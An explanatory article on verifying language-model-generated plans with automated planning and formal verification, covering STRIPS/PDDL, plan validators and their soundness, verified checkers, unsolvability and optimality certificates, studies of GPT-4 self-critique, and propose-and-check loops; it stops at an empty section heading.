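# Checking language model outputs with automated planning and formal verification

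## Plans, models of actions and the form a guarantee takes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a desired one. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a program or design meets a stated requirement. Both fields are decades older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Language models now write schedules, computer programs and step-by-step instructions for other software to carry out, and researchers have turned to both fields for ways to check whether this output is correct. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 relevant to checking agents, which are language models that choose actions as well as words.

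Plans written by a language model need checking because of how the model generates text. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment from the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. No step checks the finished plan against the rules of its domain. Training makes correct plans more frequent, sometimes very frequent, but a high success rate across many plans doesn't show that a particular plan is correct. Dantas and colleagues point out that a plan can read fluently and still put steps in the wrong order, for instance by fetching data before the user has logged in.

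Language models don't guarantee correct plans, whether or not "statistical pattern matching", a description plenty of people would dispute, fits the models of 2026. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the strongest models matched or beat dedicated planning programs on a set of competition tasks, but still lacked guarantees of soundness and completeness. A sound method returns only valid plans, and a complete method finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp therefore ran every plan through VAL, the standard checking program, and discarded those that failed. A checker is sound if it accepts only correct plans. In every case, "correct" means correct according to a formal description of the task.

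### States, actions and PDDL

The usual description goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which dates to work by Fikes and Nilsson in 1971 (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026, *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*). It is built from atoms, which are small statements that are either true or false, such as at(truck, A). A state is the set of atoms that are true at one moment. Any atom missing from the set counts as false, which is called the "closed-world assumption".

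An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which come in two kinds. Add effects are atoms that become true. Delete effects are atoms that stop being true. If every precondition of an action a holds in state s, the action is applicable there, and it leads to the successor state

s′ = (s − deletes of a) ∪ adds of a

Applying an action removes its deletes from the old state, then inserts its adds, and leaves everything else unchanged. A goal is a condition on the final state, usually a short list of atoms that must be true, and all other atoms can be either true or false. An initial state, a goal and a set of actions make a planning task. A plan is a sequence of actions. It solves the task if, starting from the initial state, each action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning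 with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition in this form and also allows negative preconditions, which are atoms that must be false for an action to be applicable.

The standard notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its first manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition, so that different programs could compete on the same tasks. They wanted the language to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, but not advice on which action to choose. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes the extension to time and numerical resources used in the 2002 competition, and gives a formal semantics and a method for validating plans whose actions overlap. The core language, without these extensions, is enough here.

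A PDDL description has two parts. The domain lists the predicates (at, road and so on) and the actions; the problem lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Here is an action for driving a truck:

```
(:action drive
   :parameters   (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
   :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
   :effect       (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

Names with a question mark are variables. PDDL writes a delete as an effect with "not" in front of it, rather than in a separate list. Truck t can drive from one place to another if it is at the first place and a road leads from there to the second. Afterwards it is at the second place and no longer at the first. Filling in the variables gives concrete actions. With one truck and three places there are nine, including three that drive from a place to itself.

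The online guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* stresses that predicates other than equality have no intrinsic meaning and are defined only by which of their atoms hold at the start and how actions change them. Renaming "road" to "xq7" throughout the code therefore leaves every valid plan valid. A human reader associates "road" with things such as speed limits, bridges and the possibility of driving back, but the planning model includes none of these unless somebody writes them in.

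### A truck and a parcel

A truck and a parcel are at A. One road leads from A to B and another from B to C. The parcel must get to C. The initial state is

at(truck, A), at(parcel, A), road(A, B), road(B, C)

and the goal is at(parcel, C). Besides drive, the domain has two actions. PDDL4J's *PDDL Tutorial* gives the usual form of loading: the truck and the parcel must be at the same place, and afterwards the parcel is in the truck and no longer at the place. Unloading reverses this. It requires the parcel to be in the truck and the truck to be at the place in question.

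Suppose a language model offers the plausible plan "load the parcel at A, drive from A to C, unload at C". A checker tests it one step at a time. Loading at A requires at(truck, A) and at(parcel, A). Both are in the initial state, so the checker deletes at(parcel, A) and adds in(parcel, truck). Driving from A to C requires at(truck, A), which holds, and road(A, C), which is false because it isn't listed. The second step is therefore not applicable, and the checker stops there because it has no state in which to test the third.

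The repaired plan has four steps. The table leaves out the two road atoms, which no action changes.

| Step | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| load at A | at(truck, A), at(parcel, A) | at(parcel, A) | in(parcel, truck) | at(truck, A), in(parcel, truck) |
| drive A to B | at(truck, A), road(A, B) | at(truck, A) | at(truck, B) | at(truck, B), in(parcel, truck) |
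| drive B to C | at(truck, B), road(B, C) | at(truck, B) | at(truck, C) | at(truck, C), in(parcel, truck) |
| unload at C | in(parcel, truck), at(truck, C) | in(parcel, truck) | at(parcel, C) | at(truck, C), at(parcel, C) |

Each precondition appears in the state on the row above (or among the roads), and the final state contains at(parcel, C), so the plan solves the task.

A plan can also fail by ending in a state that does not meet the goal. If the last step is removed, the remaining three are all applicable, but they leave the parcel in the truck and the truck at C. A person might well say that the parcel has reached C, but under the definitions it has not, because at(parcel, C) is not in the state. Which reading is right depends on what the customer wanted, and checking the steps cannot determine that.

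Definitions of a valid plan differ on whether it can include an action whose preconditions fail. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, allows such an action and treats it as doing nothing. The five-step plan "load, drive A to C, drive A to B, drive B to C, unload" is then a solution, because the impossible drive has no effect and the other steps succeed. Under the definition that Stein and colleagues use, the same plan is invalid at its second step. The choice of definition is a matter of convenience when proving theorems about planning, but it matters when the plan will be sent to a real truck, because a driver told to take a road that does not exist will do something the model does not describe.

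### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Checking the four-step plan took eight precondition look-ups, eight state changes and one goal look-up. In general, the time to validate a plan is proportional to its length multiplied by the number of atoms in a single action, which is usually small.

Finding a plan can be harder than checking one. In the example, the truck can be in three places and the parcel in four (A, B, C or the truck), which makes twelve sensible states. Each further parcel multiplies the number by four. With twenty parcels there are about 3.3 trillion states, while a plan that takes them all from A to C has 42 steps (twenty loads, two drives and twenty unloads). This task is still easy, because the pattern is obvious and a decent planning program can find it without searching trillions of states. The question is whether any method is quick on every task.

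Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially (as n² or n³, say) with the size n of the input, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, in that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

The first half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. A task with n atoms has at most 2ⁿ states, so a plan of 2ⁿ steps or more must visit some state twice, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan. Any task that has a plan therefore has one with fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check whether state T can be reached from state S within N steps, the computer tries every state M as a halfway point and checks whether M can be reached from S within N/2 steps, and T from M within N/2 steps. Each of those checks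 splits the same way. After about n halvings, the checks are down to single steps, so the computer needs to remember only about n states at a time, though it may take impractically long.

The other half shows that planning is as hard as any problem in the class. Bylander took an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with limited memory and expressed it as a planning task. Atoms record the symbol in each memory cell, the position the machine is reading and its internal state. Three actions reproduce each transition of the machine. The goal is for the machine to accept its input, and a plan exists exactly when it does. No action needs more than two preconditions and two effects, so planning remains this hard even when actions are limited to that size.

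Much of the difficulty comes from deletes. If actions only add atoms, an atom stays true once it has been achieved, and a shortest plan has no more steps than there are atoms. In the truck example, the truck would end up at A, B and C at once. Bylander proved that planning without deletes is NP-complete. That is still hard, but every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

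Nobody has proved that planning is slow, even though it is PSPACE-complete. Bylander noted in 1994 that nobody had ruled out fast methods for the whole of PSPACE, and that is still so. A proof that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve, would rule them out. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* described that question as open on 3 December 2026. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that satisfying a logical formula takes exponential time in the worst case. This has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that any computer could hold.

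Checking a plan is fast relative to the plan's length, but the plan can be enormous relative to the task. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a solution for forty discs has more than a trillion. Edelkamp and colleagues state that if some plan has polynomial length, a computer can verify it in polynomial time. The plans people ask language models for are nearly always short in this sense. A valid plan also proves that the task has a solution, but rejecting invalid plans, even a hundred of them, doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

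With those reservations, the approach is attractive because checking a plan is easier than finding one. A language model can propose a plan by guessing, taking hints from the names of things, or remembering a similar puzzle from its training. The check takes little computation and works the same way wherever the plan came from.

### The programs that do the work

Automated planning uses two kinds of program, planners and plan validators. A planner searches for a plan, using the domain model to work out which actions are applicable and what states they lead to. If it extends a plan only with applicable actions and stops only at a goal state, any plan it returns is valid unless the program has a bug. A plan validator takes a plan from any source and checks it as shown in the table above, without doing any search.

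The other three come from formal verification and deal with more than plans. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical formulas about numbers and other kinds of data can all be true together. If it is given the weights of the parcels, the capacity of the truck and the statement "on some leg the load exceeds the capacity", an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that no leg is overloaded. A model checker explores every behaviour of a formal model to test whether a property always holds, for example that the loading door never opens while the truck is moving. Dantas and colleagues name SPIN and NuSMV as examples of model checkers.

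A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, accepts a theorem only if it can verify every step of the proof. In Lean, as Stein and colleagues explain, a small program called the kernel makes the final check on the finished proof. The kernel must be reliable, but nothing else has to be, including whatever wrote the proof.

### A guarantee with four premises

So a validator has accepted the four-step plan. Does the parcel get to C? The acceptance by itself is a fact about symbols. To get from there to a parcel in a town takes an argument, and the argument has four premises:

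1. The checker is sound. It accepts only plans that solve the task as written.
2. The formal statement is faithful. The task as written asks for what the person meant.
3. The domain model matches the world. Real actions have the preconditions and effects that the model gives them, and the initial state lists what is really so.
4. The plan is followed. Whoever or whatever carries it out performs these actions, in this order, and nothing else interferes.

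If all four hold and the checker accepts the plan, the parcel arrives where the person wanted it.

The truck example is enough to show each premise failing on its own. If a validator has a bug that makes it skip delete effects, it will accept the plan "drive A to B, load at A, drive B to C, unload at C", even though the truck leaves A without the parcel. After the first step, the validator records the truck as being at both A and B, so it accepts the remaining steps as well.

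Even with the validator repaired, the delivery can go wrong in three ways. First, the formal statement may be unfaithful to the request. If the customer wanted the parcel handed over at a shop, the goal at(parcel, C) is too weak, because it is also true of a parcel lying in the street. Second, the goal may be right but the initial state wrong, for example if it includes road(B, C) when the bridge between B and C is closed. Third, everything in the model may be true, but the driver may leave the parcel at B to make space for another job.

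The four premises call for different kinds of evidence. The soundness of a checker is a mathematical question about a program, which people can test, keep small, or prove correct. Whether a model fits the world is an empirical question. Whether the plan is followed has to be monitored while it runs. Whether a formula is faithful to what the person meant is harder to establish, because a formula can be compared rigorously only with another formula, not with an intention. Dantas and colleagues see problems in practice at every stage for language-model agents: specifications with the wrong meaning, verification of inaccurate models, and enforcement that blocks single unsafe actions while the task as a whole stays unsafe.

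A little arithmetic shows where effort pays. If the premises fail with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄), however the failures depend on one another. Take some invented figures: a perfect validator, a 2% chance that the goal is wrong, 5% that the model is, and 3% that the driver departs from the plan. The parcel then arrives with a probability of at least 90%, and no further work on the validator will raise that number. (It is a floor. A parcel can also arrive by luck, since a failed premise removes the reason for believing the conclusion without making the conclusion false.)

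Not every use of these tools needs all four premises. A proof in pure mathematics doesn't depend on whether a road is open or what a driver does, so only the first two premises apply when a proof assistant accepts it. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considered both in October, after OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics, some of it with proofs in Lean. Gasarch expects people to find and fix some bugs in Lean, but thinks the real difficulty is that whoever writes the theorem in Lean's language may get it wrong, in which case Lean will verify a proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

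## Soundness: what an accepted plan is proved to do

The argument for the parcel's arrival starts from the premise that the checker is sound. Write Π for a planning task and π for a sequence of actions. A checker is sound if, for every Π and every π,

if the checker accepts π for Π, then π solves Π.

A checker is sound only if every plan it accepts is valid. A single invalid plan that it would accept makes it unsound, even if nobody ever submits that plan. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of correct verdicts on a particular collection of plans, so it can change with the collection. If 99 out of 100 plans are valid, a program that accepts everything without checking is 99% accurate but unsound. A program that rejects everything is only 1% accurate on the same plans, but it is sound because it never accepts an invalid one.

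A checker that rejects every plan is useless, so people who write validators also want the converse, that the checker accepts π if π solves Π. If the checker rejects a correct plan, which is called a false rejection, somebody has to look for another plan. A false acceptance is when it accepts a wrong plan, which can then be carried out, for example by sending a truck to a road that doesn't exist.

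Soundness does not imply completeness, which is a property of programs that search for plans. A sound checker can reject every plan it receives from a poor source, even if the task has an easy solution. Soundness also does not imply that an accepted plan is optimal, meaning that no other plan for the task has a lower total cost. A checker that examines one plan at a time has nothing to compare that plan with.

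### What VAL checks

In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the validator that became standard. They first built it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It works through a simple plan step by step, as in the truck table, and also tracks numerical quantities such as fuel.

When a plan fails, VAL can also list the conditions that would have to change. For the faulty plan that drives straight from A to C, the advice would be to make road(A, C) true. This advice is correct but can't be followed, because no action in the domain adds roads. In general, VAL identifies the missing conditions, and a person or a planner has to find actions that achieve them.

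Checking gets harder when quantities change continuously. Howey and colleagues give the example of an action that requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 at every time t between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so a checker that looked only at the two ends would accept the plan, but at t = 0.5 the value is about −0.44. VAL therefore has to find where the curve crosses zero. The same problem came up in planning for the Beagle 2 Mars lander, where overlapping activities could drain the battery below its minimum partway through.

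An accepted plan can still contain unnecessary steps or have unwanted side effects. If the driver unloads the parcel at B and loads it again before going on, the plan has six steps instead of four, and VAL still accepts it. VAL also accepts a plan with unwanted side effects, unless they violate the goal or a precondition. The four-step plan leaves the truck at C, and no road leads back. If the firm needs the truck at A tomorrow, the goal must include at(truck, A).

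Howey and colleagues also point out that a proof of soundness holds only for the formulation of the semantics it uses. Two planners can both have correct proofs even though a plan is valid for one and invalid for the other. Under Bylander's definition, for example, a drive action whose preconditions aren't met has no effect, and the plan continues. VAL was built partly to give everyone the same program to test against.

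### Who checks the checker

VAL is written in C++ with many optimisations for speed, which can make it hard to see whether the code follows the definition of PDDL. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, counted about 75 lines of VAL code for applying an action, which can be written mathematically as a one-line formula for the successor state.

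Abdulaziz and Lammich also found a bug that makes VAL unsound. Take a predicate P and objects named O, OA, OB and AOB. If an action required P(OA, OB), VAL treated the requirement as met when the state contained P(O, AOB) instead. (Both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together.) VAL could therefore accept a plan in which a truck takes a road that doesn't exist, though the bug never showed up on the competition problems. They found other faults that don't affect soundness. VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition problems.

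One response is to write a second validator, as Patrik Haslum did with *INVAL*. He wrote it in Common Lisp, following the published definition of PDDL as simply as possible, and presents it as a complement to VAL. If both programs accept a plan, that is good evidence that the plan is valid, though both programmers could have misread the definition in the same way. If they disagree, one of them has a bug or the definition is ambiguous. INVAL is slow and doesn't handle plans with timing. It also had a bug that made it run forever with type-checking on if the types in a domain depended on one another in a circle.

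Abdulaziz and Lammich instead proved their validator correct, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They began by writing down what a valid plan is, as mathematics rather than as a program. This took about 50 lines, against 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL. Next they proved some theorems about the definition itself, to catch mistakes in it. One of them shows that a plan whose actions have arguments of the right types never leads to a malformed state. Then they wrote an efficient algorithm, replacing abstract sets with fast data structures, and proved that it gives the same answers as the definition. Isabelle translated the algorithm into an ordinary program. The final theorem reads, in words:

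the checker accepts a plan if and only if the task is well formed and the plan is valid.

The "only if" direction of the theorem is soundness, which means that every plan the validator accepts is valid. The "if" direction means that the validator never rejects a valid plan. The theorem covers every task and plan in the part of PDDL that the validator handles, whatever names they use.

Users still have to trust the parser, which turns the text of a PDDL file into the data the checker works on, and the code that passes in the file names and prints the verdict, because the theorem covers neither. They also have to trust that Isabelle is sound and translates the algorithm correctly. Finally, somebody has to read the 50 lines and agree that they describe what a valid plan is, which is easier than checking a few hundred lines of optimised C++.

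Verifying the validator did not slow it much. On visitall, one of the competition domains, the verified validator's longest run took about two and a half times as long as VAL's, and INVAL's took nearly forty times as long as the verified validator's. For comparison, Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than its unverified counterpart.

A validator is trusted mainly because it is simpler than the planner it checks. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, warn that richer planning languages reduce this advantage. They extended the verified validator to actions with durations. The older definition of a valid plan resembled an algorithm, and even placed each check of a running action's conditions, arbitrarily, exactly halfway between two events. They wrote a shorter definition without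 such details and proved that it accepts the same plans as a version closely modelled on the old one.

### Claims that no plan can demonstrate

A single plan can't prove that no plan exists or that no cheaper plan exists, because both claims are about all possible plans. A planner that makes either claim can produce a certificate, which is evidence for a separate program to check.

For unsolvable tasks, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, use a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. Any sequence of actions from the initial state therefore stays inside the set and never reaches the goal.

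For example, when the truck has to be back at A, the goal is at(parcel, C) and at(truck, A). Consider all states in which the truck is at exactly one place, no road leads to A, and the parcel is not at C if the truck is at A. The initial state is in this set, but no goal state is, because every goal state has the truck at A and the parcel at C. The set is also closed, because no action leads out of it. Driving to A requires a road to A, and no action creates one. Unloading at C requires the truck to be at C, and therefore not at A. Driving always leaves the truck at exactly one place. This proves that the task has no solution without listing the states one by one.

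Every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all states reachable from the start is one. But these sets can be huge, and even the compact formulas planners must use to describe them can grow very large. Eriksson and colleagues tested the idea on 702 unsolvable tasks. With one common way of estimating the distance to the goal, their planner proved 212 of them unsolvable. When it also had to write certificates, it produced them for 136 tasks within the same time and memory limits. The checker confirmed 123 of these and ran out of time on the other 13.

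Proving that a plan of cost c is optimal requires a validator to confirm that the plan is valid and a certificate to show that every plan costs at least c. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) tried two ways of producing the certificate in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*.

The first adds a budget to the task, so that only plans costing less than c are possible, and then certifies that the new task is unsolvable. If each action costs 1, the parcel can't reach C on a budget of 3, so the four-step plan is optimal. This works for any task, but nothing verifies the program that adds the budget, and the budget can make an easy task hard. If there are n lights, each with its own switch, a good planner finds the plan to turn them all on after examining n states. With a budget of n − 1, the task has 2ⁿ − 1 reachable states, which is over a billion for thirty lights, and the planner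 has to go through nearly all of them.

The other approach works with costs directly. Suppose a state is not a goal and allows two actions. One costs 6 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 2 more. The other costs 4 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 5 more. Any plan from the first state costs at least min(6 + 2, 4 + 5) = 8. Repeating this step back to the initial state gives a lower bound on the cost of any plan for the task. Among tasks where every action costs the same, a simple search found optimal plans for 413 and produced certificates for 372 of them, and the checker confirmed 364. Writing certificates made the planner about ten times slower on average. The checker found no error in any certificate that it finished checking.

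Dold, Helmert and colleagues still describe this work as in its infancy in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025). Their talk on it, *Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* (2025), presents a new kind of certificate that an established proof checker, VeriPB, can verify. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in Isabelle's online archive, gives an Isabelle-checked proof that a valid certificate of this kind guarantees its lower bound. Language models wrote much of the entry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash worked on the main soundness theorem with the author's guidance, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little intervention.

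### Why nearly sound is different

Now replace the validator with a checker that is usually right. Suppose a share p of the candidate plans is correct. The checker accepts all the correct ones, but it also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates with p = 0.1, the 100 correct plans pass. If f is 5%, so do 45 of the 900 wrong ones. That makes 145 accepted plans, of which 45, or 31%, are wrong. In general,

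wrong share of accepted plans = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + p)

| Share of candidates correct (p) | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 8% | 0.9% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0 |

With a sound checker, the share of accepted plans that are wrong is zero in every row, so a user doesn't need to know how good the source of plans is. With f = 5%, an accepted plan is very likely to be correct when most candidates are correct, but much less likely when few are. Users rarely know p, and it tends to fall as tasks get harder. On an unsolvable task p is zero, so every plan the checker accepts is wrong, however small f is. Asking for new candidates until one passes doesn't lower the share of accepted plans that are wrong, because each new candidate is drawn from the same mixture.

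### Language models as checkers

In 2023 many researchers hoped that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a model that couldn't reliably produce a correct answer might still recognise one. A group at Arizona State University tested this on problems where a simple program can check whether an answer is correct.

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, on graph colouring. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. GPT-4 correctly coloured 16 of 100 small networks, each with 10 to 17 points, when given one attempt at each. The researchers then prompted GPT-4 to judge its own colouring and list the errors, and repeated the cycle for up to 15 rounds. The number of correct colourings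 fell to 1. When a sound program did the judging instead, the number rose to nearly 40.

The fall happened because GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. It produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks, but accepted none of them when it checked its work. In 39 cases it reported clashes that didn't exist, then replaced the correct colouring with a wrong one. The remaining correct colouring was kept only because it came in the last round.

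A separate test had GPT-4 judge 500 colourings, 118 of them correct. It accepted 30, of which only 5 were correct. Its false-acceptance rate was only 6.5% (25 of the 382 incorrect colourings), but 83% of the colourings it accepted were wrong, compared with 76% of all 500, because it also rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. The table above assumes that a judge never rejects a correct answer, so it makes a judge like GPT-4 look more reliable than it is.

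With plans, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and accepted many invalid ones. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave it 100 tasks from Blocksworld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved 40 in a single attempt, 55 with self-criticism, and 88 with criticism from VAL. The extra attempts alone may explain the gain from self-criticism. GPT-4 accepted 92 of the 100 final plans, and 38 of those (41%) were invalid. Among all 100 final plans, 45 were invalid, so its approval was very weak evidence that a plan was valid.

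Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, a false-acceptance rate of 84%. That figure overstates the problem because each cycle stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so most of the final plans are ones it had approved. The cycles averaged about 3.5 rounds, which suggests about 350 plans in all. If every plan that GPT-4 rejected along the way was invalid, it accepted only about 13% of the invalid plans it checked. This correction doesn't change the 41%, which is the number that matters to a user.

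*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a larger follow-up, covers graph colouring, planning and an arithmetic puzzle. Self-criticism lowered GPT-4's results in almost every domain, and this time the paper attributes the drop to false rejections. An error rate measured on one kind of problem, or with one set of prompts, evidently can't be applied to another.

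The group argues that the gap in difficulty between checking a solution and finding one concerns algorithms, and does not apply to a system that roughly retrieves what it has seen before. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if GPT-4 simply made too many mistakes when comparing a long list of lines and colours.

GPT-4 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Stein and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write proofs that a program solves every task of a given kind. Lean checked the proofs, and the model succeeded in 12 of 13 domains. A model that can do this can very probably follow a short plan for stacking blocks. But even if a current model rejected all 1,000 invalid plans in a test, the result would be compatible with a false-acceptance rate of 0.3%, because a judge with that rate has about a 5% chance of rejecting all 1,000. The result would also apply only to plans like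 those in the test. VAL had a similar record on the competition problems until Abdulaziz and Lammich tried it on awkward names and found errors.

If a domain model exists, though, there is little reason to ask a language model whether a plan is valid, because VAL can usually check it in a fraction of a second. Learned judges, which are models that base their verdicts on their training, are more useful where nobody can write the criterion down. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati left creative writing out of their experiments because it has no formal notion of correctness. Howey and colleagues met the same difficulty in practical planning, where goals can be political, ambiguous, secret or liable to change, and no planning language expresses them. For example, a validator can't check whether a delivery schedule is fair to the drivers, but a language model's opinion may be useful. If 10% of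 the candidates are right, even the judge with f = 5% raises that share to 69% among those it accepts, which is a great help to a person who will review them.

Requiring a plan to pass both VAL and a learned judge is as sound as using VAL alone, however bad the judge is. The judge may reject some good plans or let through some unfair ones, but it can't make an invalid plan pass. If the judge can overrule a rejection by VAL, however, invalid plans can be accepted.

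## Proposing and checking in a loop

When a validator rejects a plan, the user can ask the language model for another one, and perhaps tell it what was wrong. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a general design in which a language model proposes plans and separate programs test them until one passes. The name "LLM-Modulo" alludes to satisfiability modulo theories, the technique behind SMT solvers, in which one program proposes a way to make a formula true and specialised programs check it against arithmetic and other theories.

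Kambhampati and colleagues hold, based on models from 2024 and earlier, that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own. The loop's design doesn't depend on this view, because the loop works better if the model plans well.

### The algorithm

The loop needs a task, a language model, a set of checking programs called critics, and a limit on the number of rounds. It runs like this:

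1. A controller puts the task into a prompt, and the model writes a candidate plan.
2. Reformulators translate the candidate into the notation that each critic reads.
3. Each critic tests the candidate and either accepts it or returns an objection.
4. If every hard critic accepts, the loop returns the candidate and stops.
5. Otherwise the controller combines the objections into a new prompt, the model writes another candidate, and the loop continues from step 2.
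6. If the rounds run out, the loop returns nothing.

Hard critics test requirements that have a definite right answer, such as whether each action is applicable or whether the fuel lasts. VAL can be the hard critic for a PDDL task, and a simulator or a set of software tests can be the hard critic for other tasks. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge style or how well a plan suits someone's preferences. *U-Define* (2026), a system for planning things like a two-day family trip to Venice, uses both. A model checker tests the rules that the user marks as hard, and a language model judges the soft ones. If a plan breaks hard rules, the next prompt includes the plan and the rules it broke.

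A critic's objection can be more or less detailed. For the faulty truck plan "load at A, drive from A to C, unload at C", the critic can report only that the plan is wrong, name the first error (no road leads from A to C), or list every error. It can also suggest a repair, such as driving through B. *GAVEL* (2026), a planning system for robots, makes simple repairs without calling the language model. If a plan has the robot grasp something out of reach, the system inserts a step that moves the robot closer. It reports to the model only the faults it cannot repair this way.

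The controller can pass the objections to the model one at a time, summarise them, or prompt the model for a different kind of plan, so that it doesn't keep producing variations on the same failure.

Experts help write the domain model once per domain, often starting from a language model's draft, and users fill the gaps in their request once per task. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the rounds of proposing and checking. Correcting plan after plan takes too much time and makes it hard to tell whether the model can plan. A person who keeps pointing out mistakes until a plan is right may be doing the planning, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

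### What the loop guarantees

Suppose the hard critics test the requirements R₁ to Rₘ, and each critic is sound. The loop returns a plan only at step 4, after every hard critic has accepted it, so any plan it returns meets R₁ to Rₘ. This guarantee would hold even if the language model produced random text or the controller garbled every objection, because the model and the feedback it receives only affect which candidates are tested.

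A plan that passes every critic may still fail a requirement that no critic tests. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) applied the framework to Meeting Planning, a set of tasks where the goal is to meet as many friends as possible in the time available. The critic they describe tests whether each meeting is feasible, but not whether another plan would include more friends.

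Reformulators are a weak point, particularly when they are language models. Suppose the candidate includes "drive from A to C", and the reformulator turns this into "drive from A to B, drive from B to C". VAL accepts the translation, but the driver receives the original, which VAL never checked. With a single critic, the loop can avoid this by returning the translation instead. When several critics each need their own notation, the checks are reliable only if the reformulators translate accurately. U-Define has a language model translate each plan for the model checker, so its hard check applies to the translation rather than the original plan.

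Kambhampati and colleagues say that completeness, meaning that the loop finds a plan whenever one exists, depends on whether the model can generate all the relevant candidates. A model that picks its words partly at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited rounds it would nearly always find a plan if one existed. Random typing would too, so a user needs to know how likely the loop is to find a correct plan in the rounds available.

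A loop that returns no plan hasn't shown that the task is impossible, but it has avoided returning a wrong plan. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks with unreachable goals. The model correctly identified 27 as impossible but wrote full plans for 54, all of which VAL would have rejected because no valid plan existed.

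### How far repeated tries go

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 tries succeeds, and reaching 95% takes 29 tries. With p = 0.001, reaching 95% takes nearly 3,000 tries.

A model that solves 10% of a collection of tasks in one try may have a different chance p of solving each one. If p is 0.2 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, the average is still 10%, but repeated tries can never solve more than half the collection. Fifteen tries per task solve about 48% of it.

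For a given average success rate per try, repetition works best when all tasks are equally hard. Raising a task's chance of success per try, p, from 0 to 0.1 lifts its fifteen-try success rate from 0 to 79%, whereas raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only another 17 points. Using the average for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ therefore gives an upper limit on the share of tasks that n independent tries can solve, and real collections of tasks usually fall well short of it. In a 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 Blocksworld tasks in one try, 68 in fifteen and 72 in 25. If the tasks had been equally hard, fifteen tries would have solved practically all of them.

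Generating more answers helps little without a checker to pick out a correct one. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of fifteen answers instead of checking them with VAL, the score on Blocksworld was 42.

### Experiments with models from 2023 and 2024

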